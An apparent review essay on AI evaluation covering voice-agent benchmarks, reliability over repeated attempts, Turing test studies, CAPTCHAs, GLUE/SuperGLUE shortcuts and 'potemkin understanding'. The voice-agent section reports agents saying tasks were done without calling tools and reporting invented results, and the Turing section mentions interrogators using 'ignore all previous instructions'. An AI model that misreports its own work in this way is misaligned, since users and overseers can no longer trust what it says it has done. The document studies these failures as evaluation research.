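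*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of these tasks into telephone calls about shopping, flights and phone contracts. Both sides can speak at once. In the clean condition, the simulated caller has an American accent, never interrupts and calls from somewhere quiet. In the realistic condition, callers have various accents, call over bad connections with street noise, and cough, interrupt and say things like "hold on" to somebody else. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing. The best voice system completed 51% in the clean condition and 38% in the realistic one.

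Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, and that most of the gain came from a single xAI model that reasons before it speaks. He and colleagues cite a leaderboard figure of 84.7% on the English tasks for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 by the end of October, about what GPT-5 had scored in text. The tasks are public, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

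Systems scored lower on a newer test, *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), which included 3,825 conversations in six settings, among them banking, healthcare and guiding a pedestrian through an unfamiliar city by voice. The best system, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 67% on τ-Voice. GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded in 20% of banking calls and 67% of travel calls, so a system's average across settings is a poor guide to how well it will do in any one of them.

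Conversational skill was a poor guide to whether a system could complete its tasks. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best of the five at ignoring background remarks and took turns fairly well, but it completed about 1% of its tasks. The systems also misheard about one in six of the names, numbers and other details that callers gave to identify themselves, and a bank can't help a caller it fails to identify, even if the system understands the rest of the call.

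### Requests that change halfway through

Most of these tests give the system a fixed goal, but people change their minds. In the Tencent test, a simulated user made five requests and then, while the tools were still running, changed one of them, cancelled one or added a sixth. The table shows how often each agent reported every result that the user still wanted:

| Agent | No change | One result first | One cancelled | One added |
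|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 90% | 85% | 90% | 55% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 85% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Realtime 2 | 85% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80% | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Each column covers only 20 cases, so a difference of five points is a single case. Even so, no agent did better after a change than without one. When the user added a request, three of the five agents always reported its result but often left out something the user had asked for earlier. When the user cancelled a request, GPT Live reported everything else in 90% of cases but left out the unwanted result in only 40%.

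The agents also had trouble resuming after interruptions. When a user asked an agent to pause in the middle of a report, the agents resumed it 74% of the time on average. When the user asked a question instead, every agent answered it, but on average they returned to the report only 49% of the time, even though their instructions explicitly told them to. Not all voice agents share this fault, since GPT Live resumed after 90% of these questions, while Realtime 2 never did.

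### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An assistant that books the right table on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday isn't much use, so some tests repeat each task. The table compares a system's success rate on one attempt with its chance of succeeding on every attempt. The figures come from *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Bhosale and colleagues and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), whose test, Thinkingbox, covers 507 office tasks in writing:

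| Test | System | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shopping | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) |
| DuplexWorld | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43% | 21% (3 attempts) |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-5.2 | 46% | 12% (20 attempts) |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% (20 attempts) |

These gaps are large, but they would be far larger if failures were equally likely on every task. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every shopping task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.61^8, or 2%, of them. The actual figure was 25%, which means that it did some tasks right nearly every time and failed others repeatedly.

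GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 attempts at 44 of the Thinkingbox tasks, failed every attempt at 77, and had mixed results on the other 386, about three-quarters of the total. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent. Its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was only 11 percentage points below its chance of succeeding once, so it must have failed most of the time on the tasks it hadn't mastered.

Other evidence also suggests that newer models repeat their successes more often. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found this on every benchmark it examined except one about health, and *CausalDS* (2026) found that repeating data-science tasks made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's success. None of this work involved voice assistants, which must also cope with noise and interruptions.

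### Whether the remaining problem is reliability or understanding

One reading of this record is that a general method has solved the problem of understanding requests and only reliability remains. The dentist request no longer needs special rules, and Siri can identify which alarms "those" refers to. Katz's prediction that machine learning would never produce real understanding looks much weaker than it did in 2019. GPT-5.2 could do most of the office tasks some of the time, so it evidently had the ability to do those tasks but didn't use it consistently.

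The other reading of the failures is that understanding is still missing. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls. In 43 of them, two text models could do the task but most voice systems failed even in the clean condition. In the other 48, most voice systems could do the task in the clean condition but not in the realistic one. They attributed 77 of the failures to the voice agent and the rest to the simulated caller. Of those 77, 29 began with a mistake in reasoning, 26 with a mishearing and 12 with something the agent made up. Some agents also reported work as done before it was, which someone who understood what it means to finish a job wouldn't do. In one call the agent announced, "I've updated your shipping address", without having called any tool. In the Tencent test, Grok and Gemini sometimes reported invented results before the tools had finished.

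The mishearings don't support this second reading, because a person on a bad line has the same trouble with spelled-out names. The mistakes in reasoning support it only weakly. Thirteen of the 29 occurred in tasks that text models could do, which suggests that the voice models of early 2026 reasoned less well than the best text models. The other 16 occurred in tasks that most voice systems could do in the clean condition, so noise, accents and interruptions probably contributed. The later jump in scores came largely from letting a voice model reason before speaking. The invented results are stronger evidence, because a system that can't tell finished work from unfinished work lacks something a competent assistant needs, whether or not one calls it understanding.

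The pattern of a system's failures is partial evidence of whether it lacks understanding or only reliability. A system that understands a task but is unreliable should fail now and then, whereas one that lacks some piece of understanding should fail at the same tasks every time. GPT-5.2 mostly fits the first description, and GPT-6 Astra fits the second better. So as models become more consistent, "only reliability remains" describes their remaining failures less well. But repeated failure doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding, because it will also fail every time if a tool is broken or the written policy is unclear.

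The first reading fits better for ordinary requests. The evidence is unclear for plans that change partway through, because timing and software design may account for many of the failures. GPT Live, for example, used a separate model, GPT-5.6-Terra, for reasoning and calling tools. If the part that talks doesn't pass on a cancellation promptly, the unwanted result will still arrive. An agent may also skip information the user never heard if the user interrupted after the software sent the audio but before it played. Testing the same agents on the same changes of mind in writing would help separate these explanations, much as Ray and colleagues compared calls with text.

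## The Turing test and CAPTCHAs

The tests with simulated callers measured whether a system finished a job. In a Turing test, the system's only job is to pass for a person in a typed conversation. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, also separate people from machines, but with one small task, such as reading distorted letters.

### Turing's game and the contests based on it

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 30% of games, for example, a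 machine would match him by fooling them in 30%. In most later versions, the interrogator has to say which of two partners is human, and a machine passes if interrogators pick it about half the time.

Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it could cover almost any field of human activity. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, and the sample answer to the sum is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. He admitted that a machine might fail because it thought so differently from people, but he saw no need to worry about this objection if a machine could play the game well. He in effect treated a pass as good evidence of thinking, but did not give a failure much weight as evidence against it. Yampolskiy's proof that the test is AI-complete also relies on the freedom to ask about anything.

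Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The organisers of a 2014 event treated this forecast as a pass mark and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after fooling a third of the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out this misreading in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). They add that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

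The best-known contest, the Loebner Prize, ran from 1991 to 2019, with games of between 5 and 25 minutes. The best entrant won a bronze medal. Nobody won the silver medal and $25,000 offered for a program that fooled half the judges in the three-player game, or the gold medal and $100,000 for one that passed a version requiring a robot body. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, repeat the usual complaint that untrained judges made quick decisions under tight constraints. The time limits depart from Turing's description of the game, which has none, but the use of untrained judges is consistent with his remark in a 1952 radio discussion that the jury "should not be expert" about machines.

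### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, began with a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) tested several prompts, the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed for a person in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In their next experiment, GPT-4 passed in 54% of games and real people in 67% (Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*). An interrogator in this game can judge every partner to be human, which raises the machines' pass rates. The interrogator can't do that in the three-player game, because exactly one of the two partners is human.

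*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in March 2025, reports an experiment with 126 UCSD students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human partner. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen delayed the machines' messages slightly so that their speed wouldn't give them away. A typical conversation contained only eight messages, about four from each side.

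They tested three LLMs and, as a check that interrogators were paying attention, the 1960s program ELIZA. A basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied useful background, such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human in the 1,023 games:

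| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50% means that interrogators couldn't tell the machine from the person. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above that in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. LLaMa scored significantly above 50% only with the Prolific group. Among the students, its score was not significantly different from 50%.

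The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, since every program needs some instructions. But the basic prompt had already told the model what to achieve, and a generally intelligent system should be able to work out for itself what would make it convincing. The researchers did part of that work by choosing the persona after trying five prompts and seven models. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

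The transcripts also show that interrogators used little of Turing's range of questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI system to be so rude. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this.

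### Longer and stricter versions

To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of exactly 15 minutes with 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, both LLMs passed again. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, but ELIZA in only 17%.

Temtsin and colleagues note that the machines' margin was narrower than in the shorter games, and wonder what would happen with no limit on length. LLaMa is the only LLM tested at both lengths, and its score with Prolific interrogators fell from 65% to 56%. With about 150 games at each length, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

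They had run their own experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand without a time limit. It included Turing's game with a man and a woman as a benchmark, and 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo in the machine's role. Only one interrogator misidentified the machine, and interrogators typically took longer than five minutes. The result shows that people can do very well at this game when they can take their time. It is weaker evidence about the systems that passed in San Diego, because GPT-4-Turbo is an older model. GPT-4o with the basic prompt also did poorly in Jones and Bergen's own results.

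Rahimov and colleagues tested one model under two sets of conditions. In the simple version, people chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the stricter one, they compared a human and a machine for five minutes, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and earned a bonus for the right answer, as did the human partner. The table shows how often people identified the machine:

| Prompt | Simple version | Stricter version |
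|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Persona | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

The stricter conditions clearly helped, but so many things changed at once that the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion parameters and can run on a phone. With a persona, it passed for a person in 56% of two-minute chats, so passing a test that short requires very little capability.

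None of these experiments used expert interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy, citing Turing's remark about the jury, and Jones and Bergen left experts and games lasting hours to future work. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 games, interrogators who knew more about LLMs were better at detecting them, but in their three-player games such knowledge made no consistent difference. LLMs might also serve as judges, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests how well they do this on 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations.

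### What a pass means for AI-completeness

Since LLMs passed the Turing test that Jones and Bergen ran, either those LLMs are generally intelligent, the test was a restricted version, or the Turing test is not AI-complete.

**The systems are generally intelligent.** Turing's paper supports this answer, since he offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current LLMs already have general intelligence, citing GPT-4.5's score of 73% along with other achievements, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems. Their argument depends mostly on these other achievements. If passing were enough, LLaMa 3.1 would also count as generally intelligent, though it dates from 2024 and was far worse at mathematics and long tasks than the models they had in mind.

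Rahimov and colleagues think the test was a restricted version of the Turing test. They would let the game run longer, use experienced interrogators and have the players do things such as build a website. They think a machine that people still couldn't identify under these conditions would give robust evidence of human-level intelligence. Temtsin and colleagues likewise call the claims of a pass premature. *Who are you?* (2026) concerns a version made harder in a different way. The machine imitates a particular individual, so an interrogator who knows that person could ask about a holiday they took together.

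Four questions to each partner, most of them small talk, fall short of "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". But this answer lets critics add another condition each time a machine meets the last one, unless the conditions are set in advance. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, and they agreed that each judge would interview each candidate for two hours.

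**The equivalence is false.** Jones and Bergen come closest to this answer. They suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a partner matches the interrogator's idea of a person. In 1950 a lack of intelligence seemed the main way to spot a machine, so humanlikeness was easy to confuse with intelligence. Now a machine may have to hide some of its knowledge to pass. This also explains how interrogators could judge GPT-4.5 to be human more often than real people, which would make little sense if they were simply picking the more intelligent partner. Levesque had complained years earlier that the test rewards pretence.

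Their evidence is convincing for the test as people actually play it. It is weaker for a test without limits, because an interrogator with a whole day could teach both partners an unfamiliar game and watch how they learned it. Yampolskiy's proof is about that kind of test, with an interrogator who notices every answer that a person wouldn't give. So one can accept that the five-minute test isn't AI-complete and still believe that the unlimited one is, though no experiment has tested that belief yet.

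### The argument behind CAPTCHAs

In a CAPTCHA, a computer replaces the Turing test's human interrogator. Websites needed an automated test because programs had begun to pose as people in large numbers. In November 1999, for example, the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their schools. Each of the two received more than 21,000 votes, while every other school received fewer than 1,000.

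In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, set out a theory of tests that would stop such programs. They borrowed the approach from cryptography, where the security of a code may depend on the assumption that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers. Their argument has three steps:

1. Choose an AI problem that is hard for current programs but not for people.
2. Design a test so that any program that often passes it could be used to solve the problem.
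3. Either programs keep failing, and the test tells people from machines, or a program passes, and somebody has solved a hard AI problem.

They called this a win-win situation, as long as the problem is useful. Factoring a large number to break a code helps almost nobody except code-breakers, but a program that reads distorted words might also read damaged documents.

The second step works only if the test doesn't depend on secret material. Suppose a website takes paragraphs from a secret book, mixes them with computer-generated nonsense and asks visitors which ones make sense. Anyone with the book could write a program that passed without any advance in AI. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore required the test's code to be public, with only its random choices hidden.

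They also showed that even a small gap between people and programs is enough to tell them apart. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program solves it 40% of the time. If a website sets ten puzzles and requires at least seven correct answers, people will pass 98.7% of the time and the program 5.5%. However, everyone then has to solve ten puzzles, and once programs are as good as people, adding more puzzles won't tell them apart.

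Von Ahn and colleagues made no claim about general intelligence and did not say that reading distorted words was AI-complete. They observed that most AI problems that researchers had stated precisely and publicised, such as chess, had eventually been solved. They expected theirs to be solved too, after which websites could switch to a new one.

The win-win claim has two weaknesses. First, a person may answer on a program's behalf, so the program gets past the test although no hard problem has been solved. Second, the formal version defines the hard problem narrowly, as undoing a specified set of distortions on a specified set of images. A program that passes has solved that problem but may be useless for reading a water-stained letter. Matching the problem more closely to the test makes the argument more secure but a solution less useful.

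### When machines caught up

Programs could solve some text CAPTCHAs almost immediately. Yahoo used a design by von Ahn's group that showed a single distorted word. In 2003, the year the group's paper appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley reported a program that read such words correctly 92% of the time, but only 33% on a harder design with several overlapping words. Websites responded by distorting the text more, which did not always help. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a paper that proposed using short videos instead, mentions reported success rates as high as 60% on the text CAPTCHAs of Microsoft's Hotmail.

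In 2014 Google announced that a neural network could read the hardest text puzzles in its reCAPTCHA service with 99.8% accuracy. Andrew Searles and colleagues found in 2023 that people solved distorted-text puzzles only 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the type. Google had developed its network to read house numbers in street photographs, and the ability to solve CAPTCHAs was a side effect. Von Ahn and colleagues had hoped to encourage the reverse, in which work on breaking CAPTCHAs would help solve useful problems.

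Image puzzles lasted a little longer. In 2007 researchers at Microsoft introduced Asirra, which asked visitors to pick out the cats in a set of 12 photographs of cats and dogs. People succeeded 99.6% of the time. The researchers expected that a program would have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance, barring a major advance in machine vision. A year later Philippe Golle reported a program that classified 82.7% of single photographs correctly, which gives it about a 10% chance (0.827^12) of getting all 12 right. By 2014 the winner of a public contest on the same kind of photographs had reached 98.9% per photograph, or about 88% for a set of 12 if the errors were independent.

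Google's later image puzzles ask users to click on pictures of things such as buses or traffic lights. People in the study by Searles and colleagues solved about 81% of them correctly. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that their system solved all the puzzles they tried it on.

All these systems were narrow. The Berkeley program couldn't tell a cat from a dog, and the contest winner couldn't read. General-purpose models were slower to master such puzzles. In May 2025, "Open CaptchaWorld" reported that the best system built on a general model solved 40% of a mixed set of modern CAPTCHAs, compared with 93% for people. Models have improved a great deal since, so that gap may have closed.

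### A small task and an open conversation

Narrow systems beat CAPTCHAs, while general-purpose LLMs passed the Turing test. This is what one would expect given the long tail of topics that can come up in conversation. CAPTCHA designers fix the kind of question in advance, so engineers can collect examples and train a system on nothing else. Nobody can do the same for a conversation in which the next message may be about hair, chess or lunch on campus. In nearly thirty years of the Loebner Prize, no entrant won the silver medal, and most entrants were built from scripts and rules.

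But this doesn't show that conversation requires general intelligence. The models that passed had learned from text on every subject, so they could talk about any subject, and short conversations require little else. The billion-parameter model's success in two-minute chats is good evidence of that.

CAPTCHAs also give a clearer record of progress. Programs went from 83% to 99% accuracy at telling cats from dogs on the same photographs, so the rise reflects improvement in the programs. Turing test scores also depend on the interrogators, and Jones and Bergen expect results to change as people revise their ideas about machines. If interrogators learn that slang and typing mistakes don't indicate a human, GPT-4.5's persona could start to fail even if the model stays the same. GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-4's earlier 54% also don't form a trend, because they come from different versions of the test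 with different prompts.

A system can pass the Turing test without being able to attempt an image CAPTCHA. People couldn't reliably tell LLaMa 3.1 405B from a human in 15 minutes of conversation, but it accepts only text, so it can't try to find the cats in 12 photographs. A defender of the sufficiency claim could answer that the missing ability was easy to add, at least in this case. Two months after releasing LLaMa 3.1, Meta released versions of its smaller models that could interpret images.

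## Language benchmarks and the other abilities of the models that pass them

Some abilities that LLMs lacked took much longer to add than the ability to interpret images. If human-level language understanding brings general intelligence with it, as the sufficiency claim implies, a model that understands language should soon do well at everything else. One can test this by checking how long after models passed GLUE and SuperGLUE they gained other abilities. Researchers designed these two benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) to measure general language understanding.

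### GLUE and SuperGLUE

People can use their understanding of a language for almost any purpose, whereas most language programs of the 2010s did only the task they were built for. To encourage more general systems, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine English tests into a single score. In one test, the system decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a line from a film review is positive. Three are about whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the other four are about inference, including one made of reworked Winograd schemas. Some tests came with hundreds of thousands of training examples and one with only 634, which favoured systems that could use what they learned from one task in another. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that this framing suggested that success would be at least progress towards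 fully solving language understanding.

To find out how well people do, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, paid online workers to practise on 20 examples of each task and then answer up to 500 test questions. The majority vote of five workers on each question gave an overall score of 87.1, an estimate Nangia and Bowman called conservative because the workers had so little practice. BERT, Google's 2018 model, had trained on 364,000 examples for one of the tasks. When they limited it to 500 examples per task, its overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. But by early July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, the best model had reached 88.4.

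Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced the replacement in *SuperGLUE*. They chose eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and the systems of the day could not. In one, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and decides whether the cause was the rising sun or somebody cutting the grass. In another, it reads that a girl's friend is too sick to come to her party, and then that all five of her friends came, and judges whether the friend recovered. People scored 89.8 and BERT 69.0. Wang and colleagues thought the gap would be hard to close, but it lasted about 19 months. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a Microsoft model of that name, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and attributes much of that score to making the model larger.

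DeBERTa led by a tenth of a point and beat the human score on only three of the eight tasks. Without the task that asks questions about a paragraph, such as the one about the party, it would have averaged 1.2 points less than people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to distrust the comparison on that task. The human score came from four people whose pay nobody recorded, and they got 18% of the answers wrong. Some official answers elsewhere in SuperGLUE are also mistaken. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. A system can learn to repeat such mistakes from the training examples and so outscore a careful reader.

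### How a model can score well by a shortcut

GLUE's largest inference test gives a system two sentences, and the system decides whether the second follows from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting the right answers without working out what the sentences meant. One of their examples is:

- First sentence: "The judge was paid by the actor."
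- Second sentence: "The actor paid the judge."

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A reader can tell by working out who paid whom, but a program can get the same answer by checking that every word in the second sentence also appears in the first. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the second no longer follows, but the word check still returns yes.

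Training rarely penalises a model for learning the word check. McCoy and colleagues found that when all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, the answer was yes in 2,158 training examples and not yes in only 261, so the check was right 89% of the time.

The HANS test uses 30,000 pairs of sentences to check whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. Half the pairs were designed so that common shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any run of consecutive words within it, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply "The actor danced". BERT did well on an ordinary test of the same skill and was nearly always right on the half of HANS where the shortcuts work. On the other half, BERT and three other models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got every pair wrong in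 which two people swapped places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so a score this far below chance means that the model is consistently following a wrong rule. BERT may still have been able to tell who did what. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that it could distinguish subjects from objects in other tests, and it made fewer of these mistakes after they added HANS-like examples to its training. The original training examples had done little to make it use that ability.

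DeBERTa's high score also depended heavily on training for the test. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that it scored more than 20 points lower on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning. An early version of ChatGPT could do far more than DeBERTa but did worse on the benchmark than the specialised systems. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, it scored 58% on the questions about causes, where people score 100% and guessing scores 50%. Because SuperGLUE ranks ChatGPT below DeBERTa, it is a poor measure of generality, though it may still measure some language ability.

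### When the other abilities arrived

Four tests that depend less on language give a rough idea of when models acquired other abilities:

- ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The system sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.
- ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The system has to discover what its moves do and what the goal is. It loses points if it needs many more moves than people do, and people can solve every game.
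- OSWorld consists of 369 computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, which the system does by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. People complete about 72% of them.
- METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

| Test | Early result | Later results |
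|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0%, GPT-3 (2020) | 5%, GPT-4o (2024); 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
| METR time horizon | 9 seconds, GPT-3 (2020) | 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 (2023); 3 h 34 min, GPT-5 (2025); about 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
| OSWorld | 12%, best system (2024) | 61%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025); 73%, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 30%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026); 63%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

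The early ARC-AGI-1 scores come from a December 2024 post by François Chollet, who designed the test, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. METR published its figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later it corrected a modelling problem, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks.

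The OSWorld results suggest a lag of about five years. DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in December 2020, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human score on OSWorld in February 2026. The lag is three years if measured from GPT-4, which understood English much better than DeBERTa. Developers spent enormous sums on new models in that time, so it is hard to argue that they could *easily* have turned the earlier ones into general intelligences.

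ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest example of an ability that fluent models lacked. In March 2026 the best models scored almost nothing on it, though they could write essays and software, and people had already mistaken an older model for a human in conversation.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could point to how quickly that changed. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies' models, produced the 62.7% in the table. The other let the model use features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long history of moves, and the score rose to 99.9%. Engineers could evidently fix some of what looked like a lack of intelligence by adding better bookkeeping around the model. But the comparison also suggests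 a limit to this defence. Most of the gain on the standard harness came from better models, since Astra scored 62.7% without those features and the March models scored 0.5%.

The lag has two possible explanations. Models may have passed the language tests without understanding language, in which case the sufficiency claim was never properly tested. Or they may have understood language, but that was not enough to give them the other abilities.

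### Whether the models understood language

HANS supports the view that the models of 2019 and 2020 did not understand much. A more recent experiment, reported in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), suggests that later models had some of the same trouble. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the error with a few well-chosen questions. If models misunderstand in other ways, they might answer those questions correctly and still not have the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly consisted only of façades.

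Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. It also misjudged whether something was an example about 28% of the time. The reported figure is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would count as 100%. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

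A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, but it mistakenly halves all three rates when only one had been doubled. It still accepts the results as some evidence that LLMs generalise badly, and says people probably wouldn't fail as often.

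The lack of a human comparison seriously weakens the claim that no person would make these errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on everyday questions about causes, and found that changing a single word often led both to make the same mistake. So one can't assume that a strange-looking error is peculiar to machines, though this result doesn't show that people would define a rhyme scheme and then get it wrong. There is stronger evidence that a model's definition of a concept is a poor guide to what the model can do with it.

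Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. A model produced an example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether the example was correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another automatic test, in which models marked their own answers to questions they had made up. Training in reasoning seems to have fixed only some of the inconsistency. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

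Some researchers think that no score could show that a model trained only on text understands language. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns to predict their messages and eventually impersonates one of them. When the other person asks for help against an attacking bear, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the word "bear" with a bear. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that text alone doesn't provide it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys similar views, including the view that LLMs have "instrumental knowledge", or statistical connections that are useful for prediction, but don't grasp concepts.

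In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) reply that people might also fail to give good advice about a bear, and that an octopus with enough text to learn from might succeed. In their view, a test can provide evidence of understanding but can't define it, and researchers should say which kind of understanding a test is meant to measure. This seems right, and the original prediction now looks wrong. LLMs can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them. Bender and Koller can still say that the model doesn't know what the advice means, but that is a disagreement about a definition rather than about what the model can do.

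There is also evidence that text alone can teach a model something about the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on colour words in models that had never processed an image. Words for similar colours had similar numerical representations, and the overall pattern matched human colour perception. The same work calls LLMs' understanding "real but uneven".

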